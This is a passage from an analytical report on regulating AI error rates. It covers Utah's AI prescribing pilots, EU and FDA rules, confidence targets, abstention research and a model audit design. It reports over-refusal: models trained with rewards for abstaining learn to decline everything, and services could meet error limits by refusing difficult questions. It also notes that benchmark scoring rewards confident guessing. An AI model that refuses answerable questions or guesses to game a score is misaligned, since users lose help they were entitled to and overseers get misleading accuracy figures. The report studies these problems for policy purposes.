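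Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, and its proposal to the state lists $39 for an ordinary video visit. Each review by a doctor probably makes a $4 renewal less profitable, so Doctronic has a financial reason to want fewer escalations and an early move to sampling.

### Agreement without the full record

The results measure how often Doctronic's own doctors agreed with the software, rather than its accuracy. Even conscientious doctors could be influenced by reviewing their employer's or client's product, and a doctor who sees the software's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it. The state has since started an independent evaluation to validate the reported data.

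Independent doctors would still miss some errors if they saw only what the software had collected. The 91% and 97% figures measure whether renewals were appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. For example, a patient taking metformin for diabetes may not know that their kidneys have worsened since the last prescription. If no test result is available either, the software will recommend renewal, the doctor may well agree, and the study would count the mistaken renewal as a success.

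Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full medical record may also contain test results, new diagnoses, allergic reactions and notes that a doctor has stopped a medicine. In a memo on this gap, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or arrange a free video visit. It instead recommended a weaker rule, under which the company must encourage patients to share their records and ask those who refuse for their reason.

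The Office mainly argues that ordinary care often falls short of the stricter rule. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many medicines without the prescriber's approval, and doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals after a brief look. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the stricter rule could exclude some of the people the service might help most. The Office concedes in its memo, however, that pharmacists and emergency doctors usually meet the patient, and that a full record matters most for long-term illness.

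The memo also argues that the approved list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record would matter most. This is less convincing, because the memo mentions kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the useful contents of a record, and both metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine are on the list. The memo proposes new test requirements for several other listed drugs. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the software would have to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting medicines, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. The memo proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The state later reported that one drug had been removed.

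Unlike the original phases, these changes set different rules for different drugs. They are also easy to audit, because renewing apixaban without a recent test result on file breaks the rule whether or not the patient is harmed.

Doctronic's earlier evidence shows how much a concordance figure depends on what is compared. The company's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, co-written by its founders. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, while the treatment plans "aligned" in 99.2%. Different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, so the second figure may be more useful to a patient, but it also depends on how loosely the researchers defined "aligned".

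In a stricter check, independent doctors would review the full medical records of a random sample of patients and decide on each renewal without seeing the software's answer. Following the patients for a few months would also show what happened to them after the renewal, which reviewers can't know when they make their decisions. The agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harm it learns about, and a patient with internal bleeding is more likely to go to an emergency department than to contact the company.

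### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of it only after it went live. They also argued that renewals are not routine, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and decide whether the medicine still works. They warned that without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

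The state refused the next day. It argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every decision in the first phase. It added that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and it reminded the board that its role is advisory. It invited members to review the concordance and escalation data and comment on future proposals.

The reply answers the immediate safety concern fairly well, since a suspension would have stopped only renewals that a doctor was checking. It doesn't settle the larger dispute about whether the software should ever renew prescriptions alone. Settling that would require giving the board a say in the move to the second phase, or at least publishing a standard that the board could hold the state to. The Office has since set up a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare, but the agreement gives the board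 only the right to see the results.

Other groups raised similar objections. The American College of Physicians (ACP) maintains that AI should complement doctors' judgement, not replace it. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), denied that renewing prescriptions is an administrative task the state can safely treat as low risk. The board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that patients on blood thinners can develop stomach ulcers, and said a patient's situation has often changed after six months.

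These objections are strongest for patients who would otherwise see a doctor. Patients whose busy doctors usually just click "approve" on renewals may lose nothing, and could gain from the software's longer list of questions. It isn't yet clear from the pilot how common each situation is. At three months, the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had postponed measuring most of them until later phases.

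Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind the AI is liable for mistakes the way a prescribing doctor is. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Without such a change, Doctronic could try to avoid paying for errors the agreement makes it responsible for.

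### Which phase has Doctronic reached?

Fierce Healthcare reported that seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase, and the software had not yet renewed any prescription on its own authority. Its coverage was therefore strictly zero, and the 72% was the share it would have decided if doctors had not been checking. This can be missed in accounts of the pilot. For example, *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) describes a partnership to prescribe "without physician involvement", which is the aim of the later phases.

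The slow start is a reassuring sign of the state's caution, but the pilot could run out of time. If the first five months covered at most 250 patients, reaching 1,250 at the same pace would take at least 25 months. The agreement allows at most 24, and more than two of those passed before the launch. The initial 12 months ended in October 2026, so under the original terms the pilot needs an extension to continue past that date. Unless many more patients sign up, Doctronic may never complete the second phase, and the state would have to decide about unsupervised renewals with less evidence than it planned.

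### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

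Nolla Health's acne service goes further than Doctronic's because it issues first prescriptions, so the AI must diagnose the patient's skin condition as well as judge whether a medicine is suitable. To limit the risk, it may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that prices start at $4.99 a month and that review has three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions retrospectively up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI was prescribing for some patients by late 2026, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

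The table shows the highest rate of serious errors that would still be plausible if doctors found none, assuming one decision per patient.

| Pilot | Reviewed before issue | Limit after that stage | Reviewed in total before sampling | Limit after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | 250 | 1.2% | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | 250 | 1.2% | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | 100 | 3% | 500 | 0.6% |

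A looser limit for Nolla makes sense if the worst likely outcome is irritated skin or a few wasted weeks. It would be harder to defend if the AI mistook a more serious skin condition for acne, because delaying the right treatment could do much more harm than the cream.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also improves the timing by starting Nolla's 12-month pilot when the service becomes available to customers, so time spent preparing for launch doesn't shorten the pilot.

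Once a pilot reaches the sampling stage, the number of checks depends on how many prescriptions the service handles. At 1,000 renewals a month, Doctronic's doctors would review 50 to 100. If a fault raised the rate of serious errors to 2%, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one such error, and a sample of 50 would have a 64% chance. The agreement doesn't require more sampling for blood thinners than for vitamin tablets, although it covers both.

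### The FDA stays out

Utah can waive its own licensing laws but not federal law. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press. Under an agreement with the state's commerce department, Doctronic started by using its software on real patients while doctors checked its work. IDx, by contrast, had to run a 900-person trial before clinics could use its retinal scanner, which only tells patients whether to see a specialist.

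In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026), a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this a "flawed regulatory playbook" and argues that AI that works like a clinician needs common standards for deciding when it is ready to practise. Utah is considering something similar. One of the regulatory models in its slides for the medical board would treat AI like a trainee doctor, with an FDA evaluation of its training, a "digital residency" under state supervision, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division.

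The comparison with a residency is limited because developers can replace an AI system overnight, and the new version may make different mistakes from the one that doctors supervised. Mello has warned that once people accept such a system, its maker may be able to change it considerably with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and for training the AI on clinical outcomes, but it does not require an updated system to return to the first phase.

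## Whether such limits could work for general-purpose language models

Doctronic's software handles one kind of request, so Utah could at least count how often doctors agreed with it. A general-purpose chatbot accepts any question, so the same model may explain a blood test, write to a landlord and compare two pensions. A limit on its errors would have to cover all of these tasks at once or apply only to some of them.

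### What a limit needs

To set a numerical limit, a regulator needs a defined task, countable errors, a reference standard, a known mix of cases, and a system that doesn't change after the test. The retinal scanner met these conditions in its trial, but a general chatbot doesn't fully meet any of them.

| | Retinal scanner | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect one disease from photographs | Whatever the user asks |
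| Error | A result that contradicts the expert grading | A false statement, a harmful omission or needless alarm |
| Reference standard | Majority vote of three readers with better images | Available for a maximum dose, but not for whether to sue |
| Mix of cases | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis | Varies by country, season and news |
| System | One locked version | The developer can replace it at any time |

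Errors are hard to count because one answer, such as a draft radiology report or a court filing with invented citations, may contain many statements. If 1% of statements are wrong and errors are independent, about 18% of answers with 20 statements will contain an error, and a developer could truthfully report either figure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat any response containing a falsehood as an error, but say it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods in long answers.

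Answers to short factual questions are easier to mark, but graders can still get them wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an exact-match grader will reject a valid answer that is missing from its list of accepted answers. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested two automatic graders, a language model and a text-matching program, against carefully checked labels on 240 replies. The language model agreed with 97.1% of the labels and the program with 83.8%. Neither could reliably check a 1% limit on errors, because its own mistakes might outnumber the errors it was meant to detect.

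The mix of questions matters as much as it does in medicine. Suppose a model has the error rates below, and two groups of people use it differently:

| Type of question | Error rate | Share in group A | Share in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 1% | 80% | 40% |
| Medicine doses | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Case law | 15% | 5% | 30% |
| Overall error rate | | 2.3% | 6.4% |

The same model would meet a 3% limit with group A and have more than twice the permitted error rate with group B.

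A service that uses a general-purpose language model for one task is easier to test than the model itself. A pharmacy whose chatbot answers questions only about the medicines it sells can check the answers against the official leaflets and keep a record of what customers ask. European and US rules on accuracy mostly apply to how a model is used rather than to the model.

### What European law requires

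Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and AI for assessing credit, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must state the accuracy level and the metric they used to measure it in the system's instructions. Article 15 sets no minimum and doesn't mention abstention, so a provider could declare a low error rate on the questions its system answers without saying how many it declines.

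The article leaves the details of measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission must "encourage, as appropriate". In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft technical standards for the Act. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. But a standard could define how to measure accuracy and still let each company choose its own minimum, as MISMO's confidence score does for home values.

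Article 15 was due to apply to credit assessment from August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27 postponed that to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay gives the EU time to finish the standards and set up national authorities.

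Developers of general-purpose models have different duties, which have applied since August 2, 2025, according to CMS (2026). They must document the model, explain its capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarize the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a limit on everyday errors.

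Under the EU AI Act, a company that turns a general model into a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. If a bank adapted a chatbot to score loan applicants, it would have to declare how accurately the chatbot scored them. The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research the law, but not AI that gives legal advice to the public.

### The FDA and health chatbots

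In the United States, a chatbot is a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The law exempts some medical decision-support software, but only if it advises health professionals, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains. In January 2026 the FDA said it would generally not regulate software that gives a professional a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions, according to RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*.

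A chatbot that advises patients falls outside this exemption. But Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, suggested that the agency would not pursue products "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google", according to MeriTalk. The boundary is less clear for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched that month and which uses health records people upload. OpenAI says in its marketing that the product is not a diagnostic tool, but the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* argues that a company can't escape regulation just by saying so.

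In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI that does count as a device, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and doesn't state what evidence it will expect. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the paper acknowledges these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual kind of testing. The paper proposes testing the finished product somewhat as doctors are tested, with a standard exam, then a check in realistic conditions and monitoring after launch.

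Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten areas the exam might cover, several of which concern abstention. A device could fail by missing an emergency, by sounding certain about contested or outdated information, by refusing questions it should answer, or by sending too many people to the emergency department. The developer would set the pass marks before testing, but the FDA's paper doesn't propose any. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper also leaves open how much evidence each level of risk would require.

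The closest thing to a limit is a comparison with people. The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A device that only matched the median clinician would be worse than about half of clinicians. The comparison would also have to count a doctor's "I need to examine you" as an abstention.

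One narrow product, UpDoc, has already reached the market. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared it in December 2025, and that it uses a language model for the conversation with a fixed protocol behind it. This design avoids much of the testing problem because a company can test a fixed protocol in the ordinary way.

### Developers' own rules

Developers restrict some uses through their terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review certain consumer-facing advice in law, healthcare, insurance and finance before it goes out.

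These policies set no error rate. If customers followed them strictly, a professional would check all such advice, so the model would make no decisions alone. But a developer can rarely tell whether a lawyer has read a letter before a client receives it, and no professional is present when someone asks a chatbot about chest pain at night.

### Why tests teach models to guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace confident falsehoods to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. From a mathematical analysis, the researchers predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model at the end of this stage will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

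Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most tests discourage that. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that marking, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and an abstention earns nothing. Developers who train models to do well on these tests therefore reward guessing.

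The paper's remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and penalize errors to match. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its average score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t$, and adding $pt$ to both sides leaves $p>t$. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam mark. For a model that is 80% sure of its answer, the result changes as follows:

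| Target | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |
| 95% | 19 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.)

A confidence target could be useful to regulators because a deployer can state it in the model's instructions. A service might use 80% for film trivia and 99% for drug interactions. If the model accurately estimated its chance of being correct and answered only when that chance exceeded the target, fewer than 1% of its answers about drug interactions should be wrong in the long run. An auditor could check this by running the same questions at several targets and comparing the error rates.

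Under the same target, a wrong date counts as much as a wrong dose. Kalai and colleagues accept this, arguing that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies too much between users and applications to build into a general test.

### Do models follow a stated target?

Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 trivia questions, with a target of 75%. At that target, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three, and an abstention scored zero. Every version scored worse than a program that always abstained. When the models had to answer every question, they got 35% to 61% right. Even at 61%, a model would score 0.61 − 3 × 0.39, or −0.56 per question.

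How often the models abstained depended mostly on the wording of their instructions. A line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. A higher target should have raised the rate or left it unchanged. Even when Moon told the models how likely a suggested answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that probability with the target, they barely responded to it.

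These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Moon reports that in a 2026 version of the study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, but at 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. In an earlier test that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained too often. It declined 47% of questions at a target of 10%, when it should have declined only those it had almost no chance of answering correctly.

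Training can make models more responsive to a stated confidence target, though results differ. With a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ per error, answering scores better on average than abstaining when confidence exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 1 therefore teaches a cut-off of 50%, and a deployer who wants 90% needs a model trained with a penalty of 9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains one model to follow whichever target the deployer states, and reports that the model largely keeps its other abilities. Moon had less success with one model trained at four targets. It answered less often as the target rose, but it failed a test fixed in advance, mainly because its decisions often differed from the rule it had learned.

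*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on questions that they should often decline, including ones with no known answer, a false premise or missing details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. Newer models may behave differently, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a model which answers more questions correctly is also better at abstaining when it should.

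### Conformal methods

A deployer can apply a cut-off to the model's scores from outside instead of relying on the model to follow a target. Conformal methods for choosing the cut-off come with a guarantee.

Suppose a telephone advice line uses a model to sort calls into four levels of urgency, and doctors have already decided the correct level for 999 past calls. The deployer scores each past call by how poorly the model rated the correct level, with higher scores meaning worse, and uses the 950th lowest score as the cut-off. For a new call, the software scores all four levels the same way and lists those at or below the cut-off. If the list contains exactly one level, the software assigns that level to the call. Otherwise, the deployer can send the call to a nurse.

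At least 95% of the lists will include the correct level, on average. If the new call comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its correct level is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. In general, with $n$ past cases and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or overconfident, but a poor model will produce longer lists and more work for the nurses. (Statisticians call the 95% "coverage", although it isn't the share of cases the system decides.)

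The guarantee applies to all the lists together, not to the decisions alone. If 1,000 calls produce 700 single-level lists, and the correct level is missing from 50 lists, all 50 could be among the 700, which would make the selective error rate 7.1%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method limits errors among the decided cases directly.

The guarantee also fails if the mix of calls changes, as this example shows:

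| | Correct level listed | Share of past calls | Share of new calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common complaints | 98% | 90% | 50% |
| Rare conditions | 68% | 10% | 50% |
| All calls | | 95% | 83% |

The advice line can recalculate its cut-off only after doctors label new calls. Until then, its software will keep reporting the old guarantee. Even before the change, callers with rare conditions had much less than 95% protection.

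Moon saw a similar problem with a simpler outside cut-off without a conformal guarantee. At a 75% target, a cut-off set on one collection of trivia questions did worse on another collection than just telling the model to answer or abstain. Two sets of trivia questions are probably much more alike than the questions people ask a general chatbot from one year to the next.

### Who should carry the limit?

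The most direct proposal sets a limit for each use and makes the deployer meet it. A hospital knows what its chatbot is for, who uses it and which doctor receives the cases it escalates, while the model's developer may know none of this. But a small clinic can't easily test a model, just as a small lender struggles to test a home-value model. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

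The company that offers the finished service could be required to meet the limit, while the model's developer would have to disclose known weaknesses and give notice before an update. The FDA's paper suggests a voluntary version, in which developers confidentially file this information with the agency. A developer that offers its own chatbot directly to users should carry both duties.

Published risk-coverage curves would help deployers choose. Suppose two models have these error rates on the same health questions:

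| Coverage | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 3% |
| 95% | 6% | 5% |

A clinic with nurses ready to take one question in five should prefer X, while a service with little backup might prefer Y. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. The curves would still depend on the quality of the test questions, and developers could train their models on any that were public. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper warns about this problem and about tests that don't represent real use. An independent body could keep the questions secret and publish a separate curve for each subject. Publishing curves would not impose a limit, but it would be the easiest of the proposals to start with.

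Random audits have outside experts read real conversations, so they can measure how a model performs in use, which the other methods can only predict. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA is considering reviews in which independent clinicians grade samples of a device's real inputs and outputs. The main obstacle is privacy, because people tell chatbots things they might not tell a doctor. An auditor would need to remove identifying details and perhaps ask users for consent. If the people who refuse tend to ask about the most sensitive subjects, the audit will cover those subjects poorly.

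Staged authority, as in Utah's pilots, would let a service act alone only after people had checked enough of its work. For a general model, each permission would have to be limited to one task and one version. Suppose each version needs 1,250 checked cases and the developer releases a new version every two months. A large service could finish the checks in a day or two. A clinic with 500 cases a month would need two and a half months, and by then the version would be out of date. The clinic could pool cases with other clinics or ask the developer to keep the old version available for longer.

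The FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this approach because monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. Monitoring does catch such failures, but patients bear the risk until then. The approach makes more sense for advice on dry skin than on chest pain, and it depends on someone having the power to stop the service quickly.

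### An audit of a health question service

Suppose a company's software handles 200,000 conversations a month in which the public asks health questions, and it either answers or passes the person to a nurse. The limits below are invented, but a regulator could use the same calculation with its own limits.

An outside auditor randomly selects 1,000 conversations in which the service answered, all from the same version and no more than one per person. The auditor grades whole conversations, because advice can begin well and go wrong ten messages later. Two doctors who don't work for the company grade each one separately, and a third settles disagreements. They use these grades:

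| Worst error in the conversation | Example | Limit on the true rate | Most allowed in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: wouldn't affect what the person does | Wrong date for a guideline | None | Any number |
| Moderate: could cause avoidable cost, worry or a short delay | Recommends a cream that won't work | 5%, including serious errors | 38, including serious errors |
| Serious: could delay urgent care or cause lasting harm | Tells someone with signs of a stroke to rest | 1% | 4 |

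Four serious errors in 1,000 is only 0.4%, but the auditor has to allow for chance. If the true rate were 1%, the sample would contain four or fewer about 3% of the time, while it would contain five or fewer nearly 7% of the time. Four is therefore the highest number that rules out 1% with 95% confidence. The company's chance of passing this part of the audit depends on its true rate:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of passing |
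|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 44% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 2% | Less than 0.01% |

The auditor could instead read 300 conversations and allow no serious errors. That would also rule out a rate of 1%, but a service with a true rate of 0.2% would fail 45% of the time.

The doctors stop at the fifth serious error, because by then the service can no longer pass. If its true rate of serious errors were 3%, they would reach that point after about 170 conversations on average. They don't stop early for good results, because an auditor who checked repeatedly and stopped at the first favourable moment would pass too many bad services.

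After a failure, nurses approve every answer until a corrected version passes with a new sample. The auditor also publishes failed attempts, because a service with a true error rate of 1% has a 3% chance of passing one audit but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of five. Any error that might have killed someone leads to an immediate investigation, even if the service passes.

The auditor also reads 300 of the conversations that were escalated to a nurse, and checks that the nurse reached the person. If the doctors judge 60 of those escalations needless, the needless escalation rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 25%. The regulator could cap this rate as well, so that the company can't pass by handing every difficult question to a nurse.

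Emergencies are rare, so they need a separate test. If they make up 0.5% of conversations, a sample of 1,000 will include only about five. The auditor therefore sends the service 300 fictional emergencies, written by doctors as patients would describe them. If the service recognizes all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1% of emergencies like these, though real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly.

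The audit would take about 280 hours if two doctors each spent five minutes on every one of the 1,600 cases and a third read one case in ten. At $150 an hour, it would cost $42,000. Repeating it every three months would add about seven cents to the cost of each conversation. A service with a hundredth of the traffic would pay about $7 per conversation for the same audit, so small services would need to share an audit or accept a looser limit.

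### The case against numerical limits

A company can meet an error limit by refusing difficult questions. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions, and a regulator limits errors to 2% of the answers. The company raises its cut-off:

| | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 9,000 | 7,500 |
| Wrong answers | 270 | 150 |
| Selective error rate | 3% | 2% |
| Right answers | 8,730 | 7,350 |

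The service avoids 120 wrong answers by withholding 1,380 right ones. The 1,500 people who no longer get an answer may search elsewhere. If 10% of them end up with wrong information, that adds 150 errors, and the public is worse off than before the limit. The limit reduces total errors only if that share is below 8%.

Language models can learn to abstain on everything without anyone intending it. Moon cites research in which this happened to models that could earn rewards by abstaining. The usual remedy is to pair the error limit with a minimum coverage or a cap on needless refusals. The Basel rules are stricter and generally require a bank to count any day without an estimate as an exception. A health service shouldn't apply that rule to every abstention, because the rule would penalise it for sending a real emergency to a nurse.

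Limits can also do the most harm to people with no alternative. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that would have to meet the rules, but the concern is reasonable for people who can't see a doctor or can't afford a lawyer.

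The FDA has asked whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care people would otherwise get, including no care at all, according to WSGR. Such a comparison would stop a regulator from banning software that improves on that care. It would also allow worse software in places with fewer doctors, and could reduce the pressure to provide better care there. A regulator might accept the lower standard for a fixed period and tell users which standard the software had met.

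A third objection is that no single number suits so many uses, and that any number will soon be out of date. The US agencies made this argument when they declined to set a minimum for home-value models. It is a good argument against one limit for all chatbots, but weaker against limits for particular services, which a regulator could revise as it revises other technical standards. Regulators could also first require companies to publish error and abstention rates from the same kind of audit for a year, then set the minimum once they know what existing services achieve and how well people manage without them.
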